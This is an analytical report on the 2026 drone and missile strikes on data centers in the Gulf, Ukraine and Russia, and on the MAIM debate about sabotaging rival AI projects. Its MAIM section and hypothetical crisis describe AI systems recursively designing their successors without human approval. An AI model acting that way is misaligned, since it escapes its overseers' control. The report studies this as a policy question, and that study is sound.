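States that stay silent about an attack on a data center would not necessarily be accepting it. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a failure to react can show that states accept a practice, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A government that has condemned all of Iran's attacks on the Gulf has little reason to condemn the attacks on data centers separately.

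### The strikes in Tehran

If American or Israeli forces hit an Iranian data center before March 1, Iran's attack on Amazon was not the war's first on a data center and may have been a response. SMEX cites civil society reports that these forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, but it does not give dates for the strikes. The only strike on a Tehran data center with a known date is the missile that hit Bank Sepah's on March 11, ten days after the first drone hit Amazon. It may be one of those two.

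At about the same time, Iran's Tasnim news agency listed around 30 American sites as "legitimate targets." It argued that the conflict was becoming an "infrastructure war," which gave Iran more targets. The list could have been a response to the strike on Bank Sepah, but that strike can't explain the earlier attacks on Amazon.

Iran's Fars agency also did not present those first strikes as retaliation for the loss of an Iranian data center. If Iran had already lost one, it would have had good reason to say so. This makes it more likely that Iran struck first, but doesn't prove it.

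The strikes in Tehran make it harder for the United States to object to attacks on data centers in general. It could still argue that Amazon's sites had no military use, but Iran could then ask what military use a bank's data center had.

### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukraine's data centers and telecommunications in mid-September 2026. The table lists some of the main strikes in both countries.

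| Date | Attacker | Target | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 23 | Russia | Kyiv data centers used by the internet providers UTELS and Pavutyna | Internet disruptions for about 100,000 households |
| September 24 | Russia | Kyiv facilities used by the hosting companies CityHost.UA and MiroHost | CityHost.UA's equipment damaged and the data center used by MiroHost destroyed |
| September 25 | Russia | Datagroup and Cosmonova data centers in Kyiv | Both damaged, but Datagroup's services continued from backup sites |
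| September 26 | Russia | Cosmonova again | Data center out of operation and several broadcasters disrupted |
| October 8 | Ukraine | Yandex data center in Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Ukraine | Yandex data center in Kaluga | Several modules disabled, according to the company that made the drones |
| October 11 | Ukraine | Yandex data center in Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| October 14 | Ukraine | Sberbank data center in Balakovo | Not disclosed |
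| October 18 | Ukraine | St. Petersburg data center serving the social network VKontakte | Not disclosed |
| December 2 | Russia | Data center in Dnipro | Not disclosed |

The figure of 100,000 households comes from Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry and covers Kyiv and the surrounding region, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*. NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that a strike on a large internet exchange, where providers pass traffic to each other, also interrupted service in Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi, far from the capital.

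Cosmonova's case shows how a second strike can undo a recovery. After the first strike, the company said that copies elsewhere had preserved its customers' data, and it warned only of possible interruptions. A day later, another strike put the data center out of operation. The television channel Novyny.Live and the military broadcaster Armiia TV went off the air, and the video players on the website of Suspilne, the public broadcaster, stopped working.

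By October 8, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

On September 26, Russia's Defense Ministry said publicly that it was hitting Ukrainian data centers because they processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. The next day the ministry posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The joke was that Ukrainian soldiers would have to do without the internet, but the people known to have lost it were mostly civilians.

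The ministry has also said that the company New-Telco ran a key exchange point for the Ukrainian defense ministry's internet traffic, and that another company, United DC, handled international communications for the intelligence services. The Russian technology site CNews repeats these claims in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). Such details make the claims easier to check, but Russia has not published evidence for them.

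Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity and government communications, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military or government networks. A Ukrainian official would have reason to deny such damage, but Russia has not publicized any proof of it, though it would have reason to do so.

Other governments can draw a mixed lesson from Russia's campaign. The attacks cut off homes, businesses and broadcasters in one city, and they force internet companies to pay for repairs and spare equipment. But Ukraine has thousands of internet providers, and Anatolii Frolenkov of the exchange operator 1-IX told The Kyiv Independent that shutting down the whole country's internet would be extremely difficult. He expected operators to go down for a couple of hours at a time.

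### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Yandex was a better target for an attacker seeking to disrupt a whole country, because so many services depended on a few buildings. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group compared the company to Uber, Amazon and Google "rolled into one," according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*.

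The October strikes interrupted payments, taxi rides and online orders across Russia. Some arbitration courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. The effects also reached Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

Yandex had practiced for losing one data center, but it lost three in four days. A person familiar with its systems told the Russian publication The Bell that Yandex could cope without one, that it would have serious problems without two, and that losing three could endanger its main services. Amazon's cloud region in the UAE had likewise coped with losing one zone but not two.

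On the day of the strike on the Sasovo data center, Meduza wrote that it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data center or Sasta, a machine-tool factory still operating on the same grounds. The data center occupies former Sasta premises. Sasta supplies the Russian defense industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*.

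After the Kaluga strike, the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point named the Yandex data center as the target, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). Ukraine's next strikes make it more likely that the data center was the target, because two more Yandex sites burned or shut down within three days.

It is still possible that Ukraine aimed at the factory on October 8, saw how much trouble the strike had caused Yandex and then attacked the company's other sites. In that case, it would have learned from an accident. But a few hours after the first strike, Andriy Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian official, wrote "Two can play that game," according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*. His comment suggests that Ukraine meant to hit the data center, though he no longer spoke for the government.

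### What happened to the supercomputers

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Because Yandex uses all three to train AI models, many observers concluded that Ukraine had badly damaged Russia's AI industry.

The Russian science publication T-invariant made this argument in the most detail. Yandex cooled its servers with outside air, which would have drawn soot from the fires into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning the servers could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged A100 chips could take years, according to UA.News' summary of the investigation, *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, also doubted that much of the equipment had survived.

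Yandex contradicted them on October 26. It said the attacks had damaged none of the three supercomputers and that it had moved all three to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

On present evidence, the supercomputers more likely survived than not, though no outsider is known to have confirmed it. Yandex has an interest in reassuring its investors and denying Ukraine a success, but it has admitted other serious losses. The claims of destruction were based on fires and satellite images, not inspections of the machines, and a fire can ruin part of a data center while leaving another hall intact.

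Even if Yandex's account is correct, the strikes interrupted its AI work. In late October the company was still setting up the machines at their new sites, so they had been out of service for at least two weeks. That is much less than the years of delay some observers predicted. A government that heard only the early predictions would overestimate what a few strikes can do to a rival's AI.

The chips in Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer would be hard to replace. The machine has a ranked speed of 21.53 quadrillion operations per second, and an Nvidia A100 can do at most 19.5 trillion at the same precision, so it must have at least 1,100 of them. Sanctions keep Yandex from buying from Nvidia, so it would have to find a middleman willing to break them, compete with other buyers during a worldwide shortage and repair its servers without the manufacturer's help.

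Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* suggests that Yandex would have to use Chinese infrastructure if it lost its supercomputers. But Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so Yandex might have to wait for them. Yandex might also turn to smugglers, who have reportedly brought thousands of much newer Nvidia chips into China. A thousand chips would be difficult and expensive for Russia to obtain, but probably not impossible.

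Yandex was already falling behind in computing power before the drone strikes. Its Chervonenkis supercomputer was the world's 19th most powerful in 2021 and is now about 101st, mainly because others built faster machines and Yandex couldn't upgrade its own. If Chervonenkis survived the strikes, sanctions have so far hurt Yandex's standing in AI more than the drones have.

### How quickly Russian services returned

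Yandex restored most of its key cloud services within days by moving work to its other data centers. Russia's digital ministry helped it find additional sites, according to an October 14 headline from the radio station Govorit Moskva. Some products took longer. By October 20, engineers had restored only some functions of Yandex 360, the company's email, storage and office software.

On November 10 Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. It could not restore the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). These percentages measure the amount of data, so they don't show how many businesses lost something important.

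Repairing the buildings will take longer than restoring the services. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites Ukraine hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and that full repairs could take up to six months. Customers already occupy nearly 90% of Russia's cloud capacity, which leaves little room for those who have to move. Some Russian companies are looking for space abroad, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026).

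Yandex's services recovered much faster than Amazon's in the Gulf, probably in part because Yandex still had other data centers in the same country. Yandex also runs popular apps of its own, which it had to restore in Russia, while Amazon could advise its Gulf customers to move to other regions.

These recoveries suggest that strikes on data centers are most effective at causing sudden disruption. Keeping a large company offline for months would probably take repeated attacks on most of its sites, unless its customers had no copies of their data.

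Companies have learned from the attacks too. Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that frees it from liability for drone damage. It said the law already allowed this and that many of its services had similar terms. Under the clause, customers will bear more of the loss, but attacks are no less likely.

### Strikes since October

Russia's attacks on data centers in September drew a response in kind on October 8, the clearest evidence so far that a state can face retaliation specifically for attacking data centers. Iran did not face a comparable response, unless the strike on Bank Sepah was one.

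Russia continued its attacks despite the consequences. On the night of December 2, Russian drones hit a data center in Dnipro. According to CNews, the Russian Defense Ministry said the site provided Ukraine's armed forces with communications and fast internet for processing intelligence and satellite images. The extent of the damage is unknown.

Ukraine's retaliation may still have made Russia more cautious than it would otherwise have been. To find out, one would have to compare how often Russia struck data centers before and after October 8, allowing for changes in Russia's drone supply and Ukraine's air defenses. The public lists of strikes are too incomplete for that.

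### Did Iran's example spread?

One argument that Russia learned from Iran's attacks is their timing. In September 2025 the cloud engineer Alex Rough wrote that physical attacks on data centers were a serious risk "despite the lack of precedent" (Rough (2025), in *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield*). Thirteen months later, Iran, Russia and Ukraine had all carried out such attacks. Russia also had ample opportunity to learn from Iran. The two countries cooperate militarily, and the Geran drones that Russia sent against Kyiv's data centers are versions of Iran's Shahed.

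Iran and Russia also gave similar justifications. Iran cited the data centers' role in enemy military and intelligence work, and Russia said that Ukraine's data centers processed intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations cites the strikes in the Gulf and in Russia as evidence that data centers are vulnerable because they are large and cannot move.

But Russia had tried something similar in Ukraine four years before Iran did. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data center with a cruise missile early in its invasion. This weakens the argument from timing, and it means that SMEX's claim that the Gulf strikes were the first of their kind applies only to commercial data centers.

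Russia and Ukraine had also attacked each other's data by hacking. According to Rough, hackers working with Ukraine's security service destroyed 300 terabytes of data at the Russian cloud company OwenCloud in April 2024. Rough describes this as a response to Russian attacks such as the one on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. This kind of retaliation therefore predates the war in Iran by nearly two years.

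The OwenCloud hack shows that Ukraine already saw the value of a data center, but not that it planned to send drones, since a hack leaves the building and the chips intact. Ukraine also didn't need to learn from Iran how to attack a data center with drones. Before October, it had already sent drones against Russian oil refineries and the warehouses of the online retailers Wildberries and Ozon, which, like data centers, are large and in known places.

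Retaliation explains Ukraine's strikes very well, and Iran's example adds little to that explanation. The strikes came within a month of Russia's September attacks and hit the same kind of target, and President Zelensky described them as a response. Politics may also have made data centers attractive. President Trump had blamed Ukraine's attacks on refineries for higher oil prices, whereas a fire at Yandex does not raise them. But no Ukrainian official is known to have given this as a reason.

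It is harder to explain why Russia stepped up its attacks in September. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, thinks the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms," or ways to defeat Ukraine off the battlefield, because its 2026 offensives had failed. According to NV, ISW sees the attacks on data centers as the next step after those on ports, railways and logistics. ISW's account explains the timing better than Iran's example does, because Russia could have started in the spring if the Gulf strikes had given it the idea.

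ISW infers the Kremlin's motives from its behavior, so other explanations are possible. On September 25, President Putin said that Ukraine "must feel" Russia's strikes and spoke of revenge, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia Continues Violations of Countries Airspaces* (2026). That would mean Russia's campaign is also retaliation, perhaps for the attacks on refineries and warehouses. Both explanations could be true, since a government that is losing ground may also want revenge.

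The similar justifications are weak evidence of copying. The law requires a military objective, so almost any government that bombs a data center will claim that the enemy's army was using it. Russia justified its data center strike in much the same way as it justifies strikes on other targets. According to Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine*, it described a power station in Zaporizhzhia as a supplier to Ukraine's arms industry and logistics centers in Odesa and Pryluky as stores of military cargo.

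Ukraine's main justification, that Russia did it first, is the easiest for other states to reuse, but it only works for a country whose own enemy has attacked its data centers. Ukraine could use it because Russia had attacked data centers in Kyiv. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers would not have given it that justification.

The war in Iran may also have made Russia's strikes easier to carry out, whether or not Iran's attacks on Amazon influenced Moscow. The war used up American stocks of interceptors for the Patriot air defense system, which left Ukraine short of them, and Moscow took advantage of the shortage to intensify its attacks, according to The New Indian Express.

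The evidence suggests that both campaigns would probably have happened without the Gulf strikes. Iran's success could still have made Russian planners more confident or moved data centers higher on their list of targets. Good evidence of that would be a planning document, an intercepted conversation or a statement by a Russian official that mentions the Gulf strikes, but none is public so far.

A government without recent experience of this kind of war may have more to learn. It can now compare attacks on a foreign company's cloud regions, on dozens of small providers and on one dominant national company. Attacking the dominant company caused the widest immediate disruption, which gives potential attackers a reason to look for countries that rely on a few large sites.

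### Chinese coverage of the attacks

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported both campaigns without taking sides. *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026), published on September 27, relayed the ministry's statement, including the remark about an involuntary "digital detox." On October 9, Xinhua reported the strike on Kaluga based on Ukrainian statements and added that Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers since mid-September. Xinhua did not quote a Chinese official or military writer in either article, or assess whether the attacks were lawful or effective.

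Two short news reports are not enough to show what the Chinese government thinks, let alone what its armed forces have learned. Xinhua's neutral tone might reflect China's wish to avoid criticizing Russia, or it might just be how the agency writes brief war reports. A Foreign Ministry statement on the legality of the attacks would be much better evidence, as would an article in a Chinese military journal that used Yandex or Amazon as a case study.

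Western writers have raised their own questions about China, but these are not evidence of Chinese views. For example, Rough asked in 2025 whether a preemptive cyberattack on a Chinese data center that trains military AI would be an act of war, a necessary deterrent or a proportionate response. The United States would be the likely attacker in his example.

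## Threatening a rival's data centers to prevent AI dominance

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability. Israel carried one out in 1981 when it bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, because it feared Iraq would use the reactor to make a nuclear weapon. Some strategists expect states to threaten AI data centers for a similar reason if a rival seems close to building AI that would let it dominate everyone else.

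The data center strikes of 2026 all took place in wars that had already begun, whereas a preventive attack in peacetime could start one. The UN Charter permits self-defense, and many governments think this includes striking first when an enemy is about to attack. Far fewer accept the use of force against a danger that may be years away. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

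### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the best-known version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

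The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a country that launches nuclear weapons can expect a nuclear attack in return. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage an AI project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, therefore argue that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

In 2023, before MAIM was proposed, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI, with members willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" from the air, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes. He wanted to use force to uphold an agreement, whereas MAIM can begin without one.

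The argument for MAIM has four premises:

1. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals.
2. The rivals can see this coming.
3. They can sabotage the project.
4. The threat of sabotage is credible enough to restrain everyone.

### How dangerous a lead would be

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the paper, argues that a leading state's AI endangers rivals whether or not the state keeps control of it. Losing control would put every country at risk, while a state that kept control could use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and perhaps to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems design their successors without human help.

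*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, casts doubt on whether the military gains would be so large. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. An AI would also have no reliable way into a computer that is not connected to a network. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that destroying a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival noticed would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence.

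*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could get far enough ahead to dominate, since their AI is probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI, could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so there is no direct evidence of how much it would widen a lead.

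A government might attack even if the skeptics are right, because it would act on its beliefs. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rivals see American AI as a threat to their survival, the risk of war may rise even if that threat is technically impossible.

### Red lines and warning time

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but there is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of a recursion as a red line. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, is too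 vague a threshold to work.

A recursion would be harder to observe than to define. Analysts already disagree about how much AI contributes to research at Anthropic, and a foreign government would usually know less than they do. Satellite images can show a data center's cooling capacity, but not whether a person approved the latest experiment run there.

A rival may also have little time to react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. IAPS thinks this slower pace would probably give China time to respond to an American project, but that an algorithmic breakthrough could still take China by surprise. A better algorithm can run on chips that a company already has, so a rival may see no new construction beforehand.

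Spies could supply some of the missing intelligence, especially since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. But poor intelligence could lead a government to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this risk and blame it on the race for superintelligence. They want inspections and regular talks to reduce the risk.

### Many sites and better algorithms

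Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible, partly because the largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against these threats would take time and money that its developer needs for research.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, points out in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that the inputs to AGI are spread across dozens of facilities, unlike a nuclear program's enrichment plants. Losing a campus could still stop a training run for a while, but the developer could keep running its finished models elsewhere.

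Better algorithms would also shorten the delay by getting more out of the remaining compute. Suppose a state loses half its compute and cannot replace any of it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the state could make up the loss in under five months (log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.39 years). If it loses 90%, the delay is about 15 months. The real delays would probably be longer, because researchers also need compute to improve algorithms.

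A delay of a few months could matter if a rival needed only that long to catch up, but sabotage could not stop a determined state for good. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments have a system of inspections.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues argue that even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. For example, suppose a project costs $100 billion, its government values success at $10 trillion, and the project has only a 2% chance of surviving sabotage. The expected payoff is $200 billion, twice the cost. In a case like this, the threat works only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or the government stands to lose much more than the project.

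Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats would be useful even against such a government. It would have to spend heavily on protection, and it might avoid the riskiest methods, such as a recursion. Rivals would start with milder sabotage as a warning. If the government ignored the warning, they would know more about its intentions, which could also frighten them into attacking sooner.

Supporters and critics of MAIM agree that the result could be war. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate, and that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war. They argue, however, that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the AI race itself. This is partly fair, since governments might attack AI projects even if nobody had named the strategy. But a government that prepares for sabotage and announces its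 threats may become readier to carry them out.

Rehman and his colleagues call threats against a rival's data centers "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Their argument would be hard to reconcile with current law, because training a model is not an armed attack, but they expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger.

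### The September 2026 proposal

In early September 2026, news outlets reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted Washington to consider bombing Chinese data centers. Stokes now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He made the proposal in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on August 27, and discussed it at an online event on September 3.

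The proposal is more conditional than the headlines suggested. Stokes asks what Washington and Beijing might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, and makes no judgment about whether it will arrive. He formally recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, without committing anyone to an attack.

Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the "final option" and says they carry the greatest risk of escalation, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

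Stokes thinks that if China reaches AGI first or comes close, Washington should consider striking the data centers that train and run the system, possibly before China finishes developing it. American agencies would first have to identify which facilities to attack and consider the risk of a general war. At the September event, Stokes said the agencies should begin assessing what intelligence would justify a strike.

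Some of Stokes's other findings weaken the case for a strike. He says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that the moment it emerges may be impossible to observe. A president might therefore have to risk war without knowing whether China had AGI or how much power it would bring. Stokes also recommends better ways to track AI progress and a diplomatic channel with China.

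Wilkins and TechRadar both wrote that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but the summary of Stokes's report contradicts this. TechRadar raised stronger objections when it asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same reasoning would entitle China to bomb American data centers. The United States leads in AI, so China is currently the "laggard state" and has more reason to use Stokes's argument.

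William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that striking Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness." *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It also suggested that such ideas could later become official American policy, noting that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell went on to serve in the White House. The editorial does not commit the Chinese government to any particular response.

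### Reassurance

The United States could also try to avoid a preventive war by convincing its rivals that they have no need to attack. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. Washington would commit not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so.

Such a promise is hard to believe because the United States would have to keep it after becoming much more powerful. Penalties that matter now might seem trivial by then, and a new president might not share the old one's intentions. Spending money to show goodwill would not help much, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid an attack until it was ready to dominate everyone.

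A better signal would make breaking the promise costly. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke its word. But the assets might have to be enormous to outweigh what an aggressive government could gain from dominance.

However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can bring decisive power, a 50% chance that the United States will get such AI if it is possible, and a 20% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy other states. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of disaster. If American promises cut the last probability to 10%, the risk falls to 1.5%, which might be low enough to make war unattractive.

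Patell and Guest discuss several other measures:

- **Diplomacy.** Talks are cheap and therefore weak evidence of good intentions, but regular meetings let each side check whether the other's aims have changed.
- **Model specifications.** Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that describe how they want their models to behave.
- **Limits built into hardware.** Special chips could help prevent models from gaining certain dangerous capabilities, but the technology might take several years to develop.
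- **Guarantees about AI systems.** Developers could build models that lack the most threatening capabilities or refuse to use them. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable, and rivals would also need proof that there were no secret models.

They think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be. Hendrycks and Khoja are more skeptical of promises and put more weight on verification, such as checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. The two approaches can work together, because an inspection gives a rival some evidence that a promise is being kept.

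Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose arms control for AI. Their objection applies more to agreed limits on what models can do than to restraint in general. The United States could keep developing AI as fast as before and still make commitments about how to use it.

### Data centers in third countries

A government that wants to stop an American AI project might be more willing to attack a data center in a third country than one in the United States. Suppose it values avoiding a war with the United States at 100 points, and believes an attack on American soil has a 20% chance of starting one, compared with 5% for an attack abroad. Stopping the project would have to be worth more than 20 points to justify the attack on American soil, but only more than 5 to justify the attack abroad.

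If stopping the project is worth 10 points, a threat against the overseas site is credible, while a threat against the American site is a bluff. The credible threat could persuade the developer to stop, but if it doesn't, the attacker has good reason to carry it out. Putting data centers abroad can therefore make both threats more credible and attacks more likely.

In practice, the difference in risk may be smaller. The United States has forces in the UAE, and an attack there could kill Americans as well as Emiratis. China would also risk its relations with Gulf states that supply it with energy. China might do better to press the host to restrict the project. Clancy and Naugle include diplomacy and economic coercion among the ways to degrade a rival's AI, and a host that supplies a campus with electricity and water is an obvious target for both.

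The United States has even less reason to bomb the data centers that Chinese companies use in Southeast Asia, because it can try to cut off those companies' access through export rules.

Overseas sites also complicate one of MAIM's recommendations. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. But a Gulf campus needs protection from Iran, and China could not rule out that the same defenses were also meant to protect a bid for superintelligence.

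### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose a developer in country A has 60% of its compute at home and 40% at a data center campus in a small allied country. A spy tells country B, a nuclear-armed rival, that AI systems at the campus have started designing their successors without human approval. B privately threatens to destroy the campus unless A stops the work and admits inspectors within 30 days. A doubts that B would bomb A's own territory, but it believes the threat to the campus.

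**A stops.** The developer ends the autonomous research but keeps serving ordinary customers from the campus. Inspectors examine records of what the chips are doing, and B opens one of its own data centers in return. The threat has worked without an attack. But A could have moved the research home, where most of its chips are and B's threat is weaker, so B will probably ask for inspections there too, and A may refuse.

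**B attacks.** Suppose A stops the research but won't admit inspectors because it fears they would steal its methods. B assumes A is lying and destroys the campus, killing technicians from A and the host country. The developer still has a copy of the model at home. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, those improvements can make up for the lost chips in about three and a half months. A also now has a reason to resume the autonomous research in secret.

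A also wants to retaliate, but B has no data centers abroad, so A strikes one on B's territory. B had chosen an overseas target to avoid an attack on a nuclear power's homeland, but such an attack has now happened anyway, and B must decide how to respond.

### Evidence from 2026

Nobody attacked a leading AI developer's main training site in 2026. Iran hit Amazon's general cloud services, and Russia hit Ukrainian internet and hosting companies. The closest case was Ukraine's strikes on sites where Yandex trained AI models. But Yandex was far behind the world's leading developers, Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks, and the supercomputers apparently survived.

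The strikes support the premise that states can sabotage large data centers, since drones put some out of service for months. They are weaker evidence that sabotage can stop an AI project. There is no public evidence for TechRadar's claim that Iran's strikes on Amazon knocked American military systems offline.

Ukraine also attacked data centers inside Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response, which is some evidence that such an attack does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years, and Ukraine had already struck many other targets in Russia. A surprise attack on a Chinese or American AI campus in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

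The 2026 strikes are even weaker evidence of whether threats can restrain AI developers. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in April, and construction continued, although the UAE is considering spreading the later phases over several sites. But Iran never demanded that OpenAI or anyone else stop training a model. A better test would be a case in which a developer faced that demand from a state able to carry out its threat, but there is no public record of such a case.

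## Whether overseas sites can be protected

Companies can protect most cloud services by keeping copies in another country, but nobody can fully protect a large overseas data center from a long campaign of drone and missile attacks. Air defenses in the Gulf have stopped more than nine in ten Iranian drones and missiles, but those that got through have still closed large sites. Backup copies help much less when a developer needs tens of thousands of AI chips in one place, or when the law requires data to stay in one country.

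### Air defense

Air defense protects a whole area, including the power lines that supply a data center. In the first nine days of the war, the UAE detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342 (94.4%), according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). By the April 8 ceasefire, the UAE had intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles, according to the Elrom Center at Tel Aviv University.

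These figures come from the UAE, which stopped reporting interceptions separately in the second week of the war. Cancian and Park (2026) note in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the United States has not verified the figures, but they consider them consistent with what Ukraine achieves when it has enough interceptors.

The UAE had help with its defense. JINSA's *The Eroding Shield* (2026) credits the region's high interception rate to years of joint preparation and describes a surge of American missile defense batteries, aircraft carriers and fighter jets. In another crisis, the United States could need the same equipment elsewhere.

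Drones are harder to stop than missiles in some ways. They fly low and change course easily, so radars often miss them. Iran also destroyed some of the region's early-warning radars at the start of the war, and most Gulf air defenses are designed for missiles and rockets rather than drones.

Intercepting a drone usually costs far more than building one. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, estimated that the UAE spent $20–28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones, according to Semafor's *Mohammed's view*. She puts the price of an Iranian Shahed at $20,000–50,000, Middle East Eye reports. On these estimates, 20 drones would cost Iran $400,000 to $1 million and the defender $8–28 million, which is still a small fraction of the value of a campus worth tens of billions.

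The supply of interceptors is a more serious limit than their price. Fabian Hoffmann, who studies missile technology, estimated that the UAE used 20–40% of its ballistic missile interceptors in the first 48 hours, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Iran fired 165 ballistic missiles at the country in that time. Hoffmann assumed that the defenders fired an average of 2.5 interceptors at each missile, and that American batteries fired about half of those interceptors. At the rate he estimated, the UAE would have run out in five to ten days, but Iran's launches fell sharply after the fourth day.

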